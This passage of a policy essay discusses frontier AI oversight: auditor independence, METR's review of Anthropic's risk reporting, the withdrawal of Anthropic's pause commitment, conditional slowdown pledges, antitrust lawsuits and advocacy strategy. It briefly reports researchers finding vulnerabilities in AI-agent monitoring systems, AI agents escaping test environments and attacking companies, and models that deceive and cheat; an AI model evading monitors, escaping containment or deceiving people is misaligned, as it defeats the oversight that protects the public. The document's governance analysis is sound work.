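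An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so bad news about a leading model could hurt its other work. Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic as a client.

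Financial auditors have a similar problem, because they too are paid by the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing all financial ties, standardising contracts so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before they move between an auditor and a developer. At AAL-3 they would require the money to come from somebody other than the audited company. Advocates could ask for this earlier. All large developers could pay a levy into a fund that an independent body distributes, so that no developer pays its own auditor directly and the total cost does not increase.

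#### Confidentiality

Every evaluator with access to a developer's secrets is another place they could be stolen from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

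A developer can therefore have honest reasons to object to giving auditors deep access. It can reduce the danger by having them work on monitored equipment at its premises, or by dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. Companies already take such precautions when they examine each other's records before a merger.

These precautions do not help the public judge a redacted report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Under their proposal for AAL-3, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. This demand is particularly useful because it meets Anthropic's objection that competitors could learn from the details, so a company that refused to let even a public authority read the full report would have to give another reason. Mowshowitz supports the blunter method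 of having Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment.

#### Speed

METR's review of the August report was reliable but already out of date when it appeared, just over 16 weeks after 15 July, the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was by then improving its models at twice the old rate, it had made as much progress in those weeks as it would previously have made in about seven months.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, since a developer may change a filter, connect a model to a new tool or release a new version. They recommend matching each check to the speed of what it examines:

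- An auditor reviews slow-moving matters, such as safety culture and the way decisions are made, once or twice a year.
- A release, a large training run or a serious incident triggers a separate review.
- Software continuously monitors the parts that change fastest.

An annual audit like the one Illinois will require suits matters that change slowly. It could easily miss a model that a developer trains, uses internally and replaces between two audits. Embedded evaluators are less likely to miss such a model, because they are already on site when something changes.

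### Should access come before standards?

An audit in the ordinary sense needs a standard. METR's reviewers could compare the private data with Anthropic's published claim about its progress and with a threshold the company had set. Without these, they could not have said that Anthropic had understated its progress or might have crossed the threshold. This supports the usual order, in which a company publishes a framework and an auditor then checks it.

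The usual order works badly when a developer's published commitments are weak, because the company can pass the audit and advertise the certificate. Higher assurance does not solve this, since an AAL-4 audit could prove beyond doubt that a developer had kept a trivial promise.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that much of the current discussion turns to verification too early, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove and nobody has settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra thinks verification is valuable, but that new evidence from outside investigators is needed more. The investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as possible. Developers and independent scientists could then use the results to write standards.

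METR's November assessment followed roughly this method. It did not need a promise from Anthropic, because METR was answering a factual question about how fast the models were improving. Much shorter investigations have also found problems that no published standard would have revealed. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, also in three weeks. A campaigner who had only read the companies' frameworks could not have known to ask for these fixes.

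Early access can also help advocates design limits. For example, Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one needs a start date. METR received the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders never see if the company does not release the model. A law could start the waiting period on that date.

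However, Cotra's method depends on publishing the evidence, and Anthropic's November redactions prevented much of that. She favors openness because developers learn from each other mostly through public documents, outside scientists can join the discussion only if they have the data, and readers can judge an evaluator only if they can inspect its reasoning. The redactions made all three harder. The assessment alerted people to the acceleration but gave them little they could use to write a technical standard.

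Gyges would add that a company can use friendly evaluators to delay real oversight. A developer could invite an outsider to study a harmless question, praise its own openness and decline all other requests. Advocates can make this harder by asking that evaluators choose the questions and publish a list of the requests the company refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

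Investigation and publication can therefore begin together, while a detailed audit should wait until there is something worth auditing. A workable order for the demands would be:

1. An outsider tests every new model before the company uses it widely, and publishes the results. This is about as demanding as AAL-1, and METR already does something similar for some releases.
2. Evaluators investigate questions of their own choice inside the company for several months. They report every refusal and say which conclusions rest on redacted evidence, while a public authority receives the full report.
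3. Advocates use the findings to ask for specific thresholds and safeguards in the company's framework or in law.
4. An auditor checks the whole company against those standards at AAL-2, including the models it uses only internally, and repeats the relevant parts after a major release or incident.
5. A law guarantees the evaluators' access, so that a company cannot withdraw it after a critical report.

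The fifth demand can be made before the other four are met. Illinois's audit duty will begin in 2028 whether or not developers there have written good frameworks, and a legislature could at any time amend the duty to include a right of access. The first two demands are still worth making now because they need no new law or agreed standard. Each developer that accepts them also makes it harder for others to claim that outside investigators would put their secrets at risk.

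## Can one company be held to a binding limit, or must limits cover every developer?

The best evidence on whether one company can bind itself comes from Anthropic, which promised in September 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It never paused under that promise and withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that one company's restraint may not make the world safer while its competitors continue development.

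### The 2023 promise

Anthropic (2023) promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to stop building more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the AI Safety Level (ASL) it was about to reach. Each level in the series had its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The policy covered catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

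Anthropic also wanted every other frontier developer to adopt such a policy. The theory was that voluntary thresholds would spread from company to company and that governments would then write them into law. This depended on timing. A pause would do little harm to Anthropic's business while its models were far below the dangerous levels, and by the time a pause would do serious harm, its competitors would ideally be under the same rule.

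When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) states the promise more bluntly, calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's commitment also had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, quote both versions of it. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The October 2024 version was much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would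 then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. From then on, the commitment depended on competitors' safeguards, and Anthropic alone decided whether those were adequate.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records several earlier adjustments:

- In October 2024 Anthropic extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months' worth of model improvements to six.
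- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.
- In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. It found, for example, that the three-month schedule made its staff run frequent tests when they could have been developing better ones. But Anthropic had promised to pause if it failed to meet its requirements, and the requirements for the highest levels remained vague. In 2023 it committed to writing the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, and Williams and Freund report that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

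### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

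It also argued that triggers with severe consequences discourage honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave the company a reason not to make the declaration. Similarly, a factory that must close for a month whenever a sensor detects a leak has a reason to buy a less sensitive sensor.

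Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning committing itself to limits it could not later abandon (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He conceded that readers could easily think Anthropic had firmly promised to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

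The difficulty of the required protections also mattered. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took. The old policy would later have required RAND Level 4 security, which is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks Level 5 is not currently possible for anyone.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, some readers disputed the history, discussing an earlier essay that favoured commitments to delay AI development if safeguards were not ready. One reader thought it would be odd if the essay had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying" without saying so. But the essay also warned that responsible developers might end up keeping such commitments when nobody could enforce them on every developer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Karnofsky was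 not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and treats their removal as a question of how far anyone can trust the company's promises.

### What replaced the pause

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose risks Anthropic cannot reduce to an acceptable level | Pause development and release, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause. Anthropic explains in a Risk Report whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
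| Security against theft by governments | A requirement for more capable future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strong safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from more modest safeguards, and promises stronger ones if competitors have them or it has a clear lead |
| AI able to replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic makes a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
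| Future safety work | Broad standards for higher levels | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are not hard commitments |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If its models pose significant risks, it must acknowledge this in the report, even if it thinks they add little to the danger from other companies' models. If it uses that comparison as a major reason to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

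Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not have that effect. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have made further promises that required little sacrifice, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. They add that if the real problem is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

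In the policy's favour, they think Anthropic had three options once it believed that pausing alone would be self-defeating. It could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and argue that its own model added little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to understate the risk. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought dropping the promise lost less than other critics did.

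This argument is good on honesty but less reassuring on safety, because a campaigner who wanted a limit on development has instead received a better description of the danger.

The new policy has not clearly removed the incentive to avoid admitting that a threshold has been met either, because the admission can still alarm the public, regulators or investors. In August 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, it published the risk report that METR later judged to understate how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. But in November Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which it might have been slower to do if a pause had followed automatically.

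### Did the promise hold only while it was cheap?

Anthropic kept the pause commitment for 29 months, while its models were below the levels at which a pause would have been ruinously expensive, and abandoned it as they neared those levels. One case cannot establish a general rule, but this one fits the comparison between what a company loses by holding out and what it loses by conceding. A company that limits itself bears the whole loss, while its competitors share the safety benefit and can take its customers.

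The November declaration shows how Anthropic's policy changed. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold is met when AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. The old policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached it without the required safeguards, unless it used the escape clause. Under the new policy, Anthropic does not have to stop, but it must pursue ambitious security projects, monitor its internal AI development closely, and publish Risk Reports that at least one outside party has reviewed.

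Defenders of single-company limits reply first that a company faces consequences for breaking a public promise. Williams and Freund agree that if Anthropic had released an unsafe model despite its promise, it would have attracted intense scrutiny and perhaps regulation. The defenders' second reply is that the promise changed how Anthropic worked. The company says its policy forced it to prioritize difficult safety measures, and it did build the ASL-3 protections.

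But the promise did much more to deter breaking the rule than to deter rewriting it. Anthropic changed the policy openly, before any model had triggered a pause, and the main consequence was lost trust. Nine months later, it had a stock market debut that The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) calls record-breaking, so the lost trust clearly did not keep investors away. Campaigners could make rewriting harder by asking a developer to give a year's notice before weakening a limit, or to get an outside body's consent. A contract with a large customer could make either condition enforceable.

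The second reply is that the theory worked, because other companies copied the RSP and California, New York and the European Union drew on such frameworks in their laws. This is an important success for starting with one company. But the companies and legislators copied some parts more readily than others. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to write down a limit but doesn't require that limit to be strict.

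A limit on one company can be a useful early demand if it produces a written standard, a working safeguard or a precedent that legislators can copy. It is a poor final demand. Advocates who win one should try to extend it to competitors while it still restricts the company very little, because they may not have the company's support once the restrictions become significant.

### "We will if they will"

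A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a limit if named competitors accept it too. It is meant to remove each company's fear of falling behind. The following example uses invented points to show how good each outcome is for two companies, with A's points first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing. If B slows down, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. If A unconditionally promises to slow down, B races and A gets nothing.

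Now suppose each company promises to slow down only if the other does, and each can see what the other is doing. Neither can get 4 points any more, because its competitor will start racing as soon as it cheats, so each must choose between 3 points for slowing down and 1 for racing. The offer is also safe to make, because if B refuses it, A races and gets the 1 point it would have had anyway.

#### How good the verification must be

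All this depends on A catching B's cheating in time. Let *p* be the probability that A discovers B's secret racing before B has gained from it. B expects *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 points from cheating, which equals 4 − 3*p*. Slowing honestly gives B 3 points, so B keeps its word if *p* is greater than one third.

The required probability rises with the value of winning. If winning the race in secret were worth 10 points, B would expect 10 − 9*p* from cheating, and *p* would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78 percent. Developers who think the first company to automate AI research will dominate the industry would therefore need very reliable checks before they trusted each other. Published policies would not be enough. Embedded evaluators, or auditors working at the higher levels of audit, would have to see how each company uses its computing power and its unreleased models.

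#### How each company can end up waiting

Conditional promises from two companies can also produce no action. If each says "We will slow down if they do," both could slow down, but both could also keep racing without breaking their word, because each can wait for the other to move first.

Statements by company leaders come close to this. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks a slightly slower pace might be better for society, and that Amodei would prefer a slowdown if someone could enforce it across competitors. Anthropic went a little further in June 2026, when it urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). None of these statements specifies who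 must agree or when the slowdown would begin.

A common start date solves part of the problem. Each company could deposit a signed commitment with a third party, and all the commitments would take effect on the same day once enough companies had signed. Many treaties work this way, but requiring too many signatures is risky. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, and several holdouts have kept it from entering into force for decades.

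#### The conditions Anthropic set

Anthropic made two conditional promises to delay in version 3.0, both about "highly capable" models, which it defines in nearly the same way as its threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
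- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

There is a large gap between the two. Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. The condition about competitors is also hard to meet because it covers all of them. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of having strong protections, the chance that all five did would be about 33 percent.

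The burden of proof has also moved. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed evidence that a competitor was careless before it could relax. Now it has to delay only if it has evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies, and poor evidence now favours carrying on, where it used to favour caution.

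Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on competitors. Since Anthropic now says it has met the threshold for automated research, advocates could ask it to publish its judgment on each condition: whether it has a significant lead, and which competitors it believes have adequate protections. Answering would take little effort, and competitors would learn what they have to demonstrate before Anthropic's promise binds.

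### Anthropic slows down alone

In September 2026 Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's first pacing essay, reported Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless announced several steps that did not depend on its competitors.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers can use the model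 during those two weeks.

Amodei considers six weeks significant because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the January run can start with methods that were not ready in November.

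The waiting period could matter more. If the leading developer kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland's group expects the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later than otherwise, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. They are also little guide to when the first such system would exist anywhere if a competitor without a waiting period overtook Anthropic.

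Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days.

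The length of the delay does not capture everything it achieved. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. If those people stay in their new jobs, these steps could reduce risk by more than the forecasts of delay suggest. Practising a waiting period also shows whether a company can operate one, which Lifland counts as a benefit.

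Still, Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and recommended 60 to 90 for a law that would bind everyone. The gap is consistent with the lesson of the RSP, that the company accepts a modest limit alone but wants a more burdensome one only if its competitors face it too. Parekh adds that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so they are not binding limits, and Anthropic can end them when it likes.

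Mowshowitz doubts that leading by example can close this gap. Amodei accepts that a company does most to improve other companies' practices when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the example it sets is worth speeding up the field.

### Limits that would cover every developer

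The speed limit in Amodei's proposed law would work like Anthropic's waiting period, but a company could not drop it. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei argues that a ban on all AI help with AI research would be impractical, because developers have used AI for years in routine tasks such as filtering data. But he also thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period gives people time to study each model before it helps to make the next.

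Lifland supports the waiting period and would make it longer. His group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the later milestone of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The group makes the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

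The wording could let a developer divide one large improvement into many small ones and say that none was "significantly" better than the last. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. They would also have to separate safety research from capability research. An engineer who uses a new model to find faults in training software may make that software both safer and faster. An outsider would need to see what staff asked the model to do, because a company that classified its own projects could relabel capability research as safety work.

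Amodei's fifth principle would go beyond delay and stop companies from training or deploying models above set capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. He wants the government to be able to block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Such a cap would restrain a company even if no one could prove that its next model was dangerous. It would also slow harmless research, but an inspector can count computer chips more easily than judge an argument about whether a model is safe.

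Anthropic's own policy supports covering every developer. Anthropic concludes there that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, decide which must make a case for safety, and judge whether each case is good enough. But a national law would not bind foreign companies. Amodei estimates that the United States is rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. An American limit could last about as long as that lead, but it could not safely last much longer unless China adopted a matching limit or export controls slowed China down too.

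### The antitrust problem

Until such a law exists, competitors could agree on a limit among themselves. American antitrust law makes this risky, because section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and companies normally compete by improving their products as fast as they can.

Amodei saw this difficulty and wrote in his September essay that the government should mediate safety talks between companies, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, responded favourably on the day the essay appeared, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day his policy chief, Chris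 Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, seeks triple damages and an order to stop the alleged slowdown agreement.

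The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's reply as an acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal danger, and the decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies could itself end in catastrophe.

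If a court accepted this reasoning, conditional commitments would be risky. A public statement that "we will slow down if they do" looks very much like an offer, and a competitor's reply of "so will we" looks like acceptance. The companies can answer that supporting a general goal is different from agreeing on a particular pace. The evidence in the complaint would be much more damaging if they had set a common timetable, but a vague understanding would do less for safety.

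#### Would a waiver help?

Officials were hostile to the proposed antitrust exemption. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

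Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many of the experts would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert doubted that agencies or courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from unsafe work.

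Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. An agreement on when to train the next model would be the most valuable for pacing, but it is probably also the most open to antitrust challenge. Sharing methods for testing dangerous models is probably easier to defend, since it need not reduce competition.

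A business review letter would reduce the risk of a government case, but it would not stop private customers from suing, as the *Buist* plaintiffs did. A statute would give much firmer protection, because companies that obey the same legal limit do not need to agree on it. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Advocates could therefore ask each developer separately to endorse a specific waiting period in law, and to say publicly how many days it would accept.

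## Should advocates open with the small demand or the large one?

Many advocates want a law that limits every frontier developer, but they disagree about whether to ask for it straight away. Supporters of disclosure laws ask first for something legislators will probably pass, and plan to build on it. ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI want governments to prohibit or halt the most dangerous development, and they think smaller requests mislead people about the danger. Others want some groups to make the small demand while different groups make the large one.

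### The argument for starting small

Shortly before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a coalition that included the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California wrote to him to support the bill. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill* reports that the groups compared AI with social media, which policymakers had failed to regulate when it was new, and asked for "basic transparency measures" so that the state would not be similarly unprepared for AI. They also stressed that the bill covered only the most powerful companies, which left fewer businesses with a reason to oppose it.

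Supporters of this approach expect an early law to produce evidence, institutions and allies for the next one. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed a year later, is good evidence that it can. After AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, he told two state agencies to study four changes to the law:

- Independent verification organisations would work inside the offices of all large frontier developers.
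- They would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to produce.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and the same organisations would keep testing whether it worked.
- Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The second and fourth changes extend duties in SB 53. The first three rely on independent verification organisations, which California will certify under a separate law that Newsom signed earlier that month. Without the earlier laws, officials would have had to create the documents, the inspectors and the reporting system all at once.

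Advocates can support a small first step even if they think the danger is extreme. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's practices far from adequate, yet he backs, as a minimum, the five principles Amodei wants in a federal law. He strongly agrees with two conditions Amodei attaches, that federal law should mostly leave states free to adopt stronger rules and that a company that complies should still be liable if it carelessly causes harm. He would accept preemption of state law only on the specific matters the federal law already covers.

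The condition about states matters because companies may accept a small law only if it preempts state laws, as in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to Congress. Advocates who start small therefore need to check what a bill would stop states from doing as well as what it would require.

### The argument for opening with a ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would make it illegal to develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An entity that tried to evade the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

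The bill also contains smaller demands, but they come after the large one. Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before public deployment. The department would also work with the State Department to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would stop development first and make companies provide information in order to resume, whereas an advocate of disclosure would start by asking for information and might eventually ask for a power to stop development.

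Supporters of large opening demands have three main reasons for this order.

The first argument for opening with the large demand is that it is honest about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made this argument in 2023, when he refused to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Thousands of people had signed it, but he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. His Time essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. If campaigners say AI could kill everyone and then ask for a published policy, a listener may reasonably conclude that they do not mean it. ControlAI states the danger and the remedy together. Its *Superintelligent AI* compares the risk of extinction to that of nuclear war and says that prohibiting superintelligence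 can prevent it.

The second is that time may be short. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years. If he is right, an escalation ladder that takes ten years to climb would be too slow to help. PauseAI wants a global halt to training the most powerful general AI until developers can build it safely and under democratic control. A coalition with a similar demand marched in London on 28 February 2026, targeting the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition asked for a global pause on frontier research and for citizens' assemblies whose decisions the government would have to implement.

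The third is that modest demands let companies look responsible. Casar objected to voluntary commitments that each company bases on its own tolerance for risk, and said no other industry works this way. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a similar warning against letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". This criticism also applies to SB 53, which still lets each company write its own safety framework.

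The bill gained some support inside the companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go either extremely well or extremely badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

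Cappelletti also reports that the bill faced long odds in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Its definitions may make it harder to pass. Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans. Amodei has said that today's models can already deceive and cheat, so a strict reading could cover products that millions of people use. Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The article also reports that by November Casar was calling a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. So at least one sponsor of the large demand was willing to put forward a smaller one within about two months.

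### SB 1047 and the route to SB 53

California is the best available test of the two approaches, because one state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced a demanding bill and then a modest one.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training began, the bill required a developer to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. For a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent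 threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine would be $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress. After legislators amended it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on the cost and size of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would make critical decisions or operate in a high-risk setting.

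Newsom announced a group of experts on the day he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener based SB 53 on the recommendations in the group's 2025 report on frontier AI policy. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it one year after the veto.

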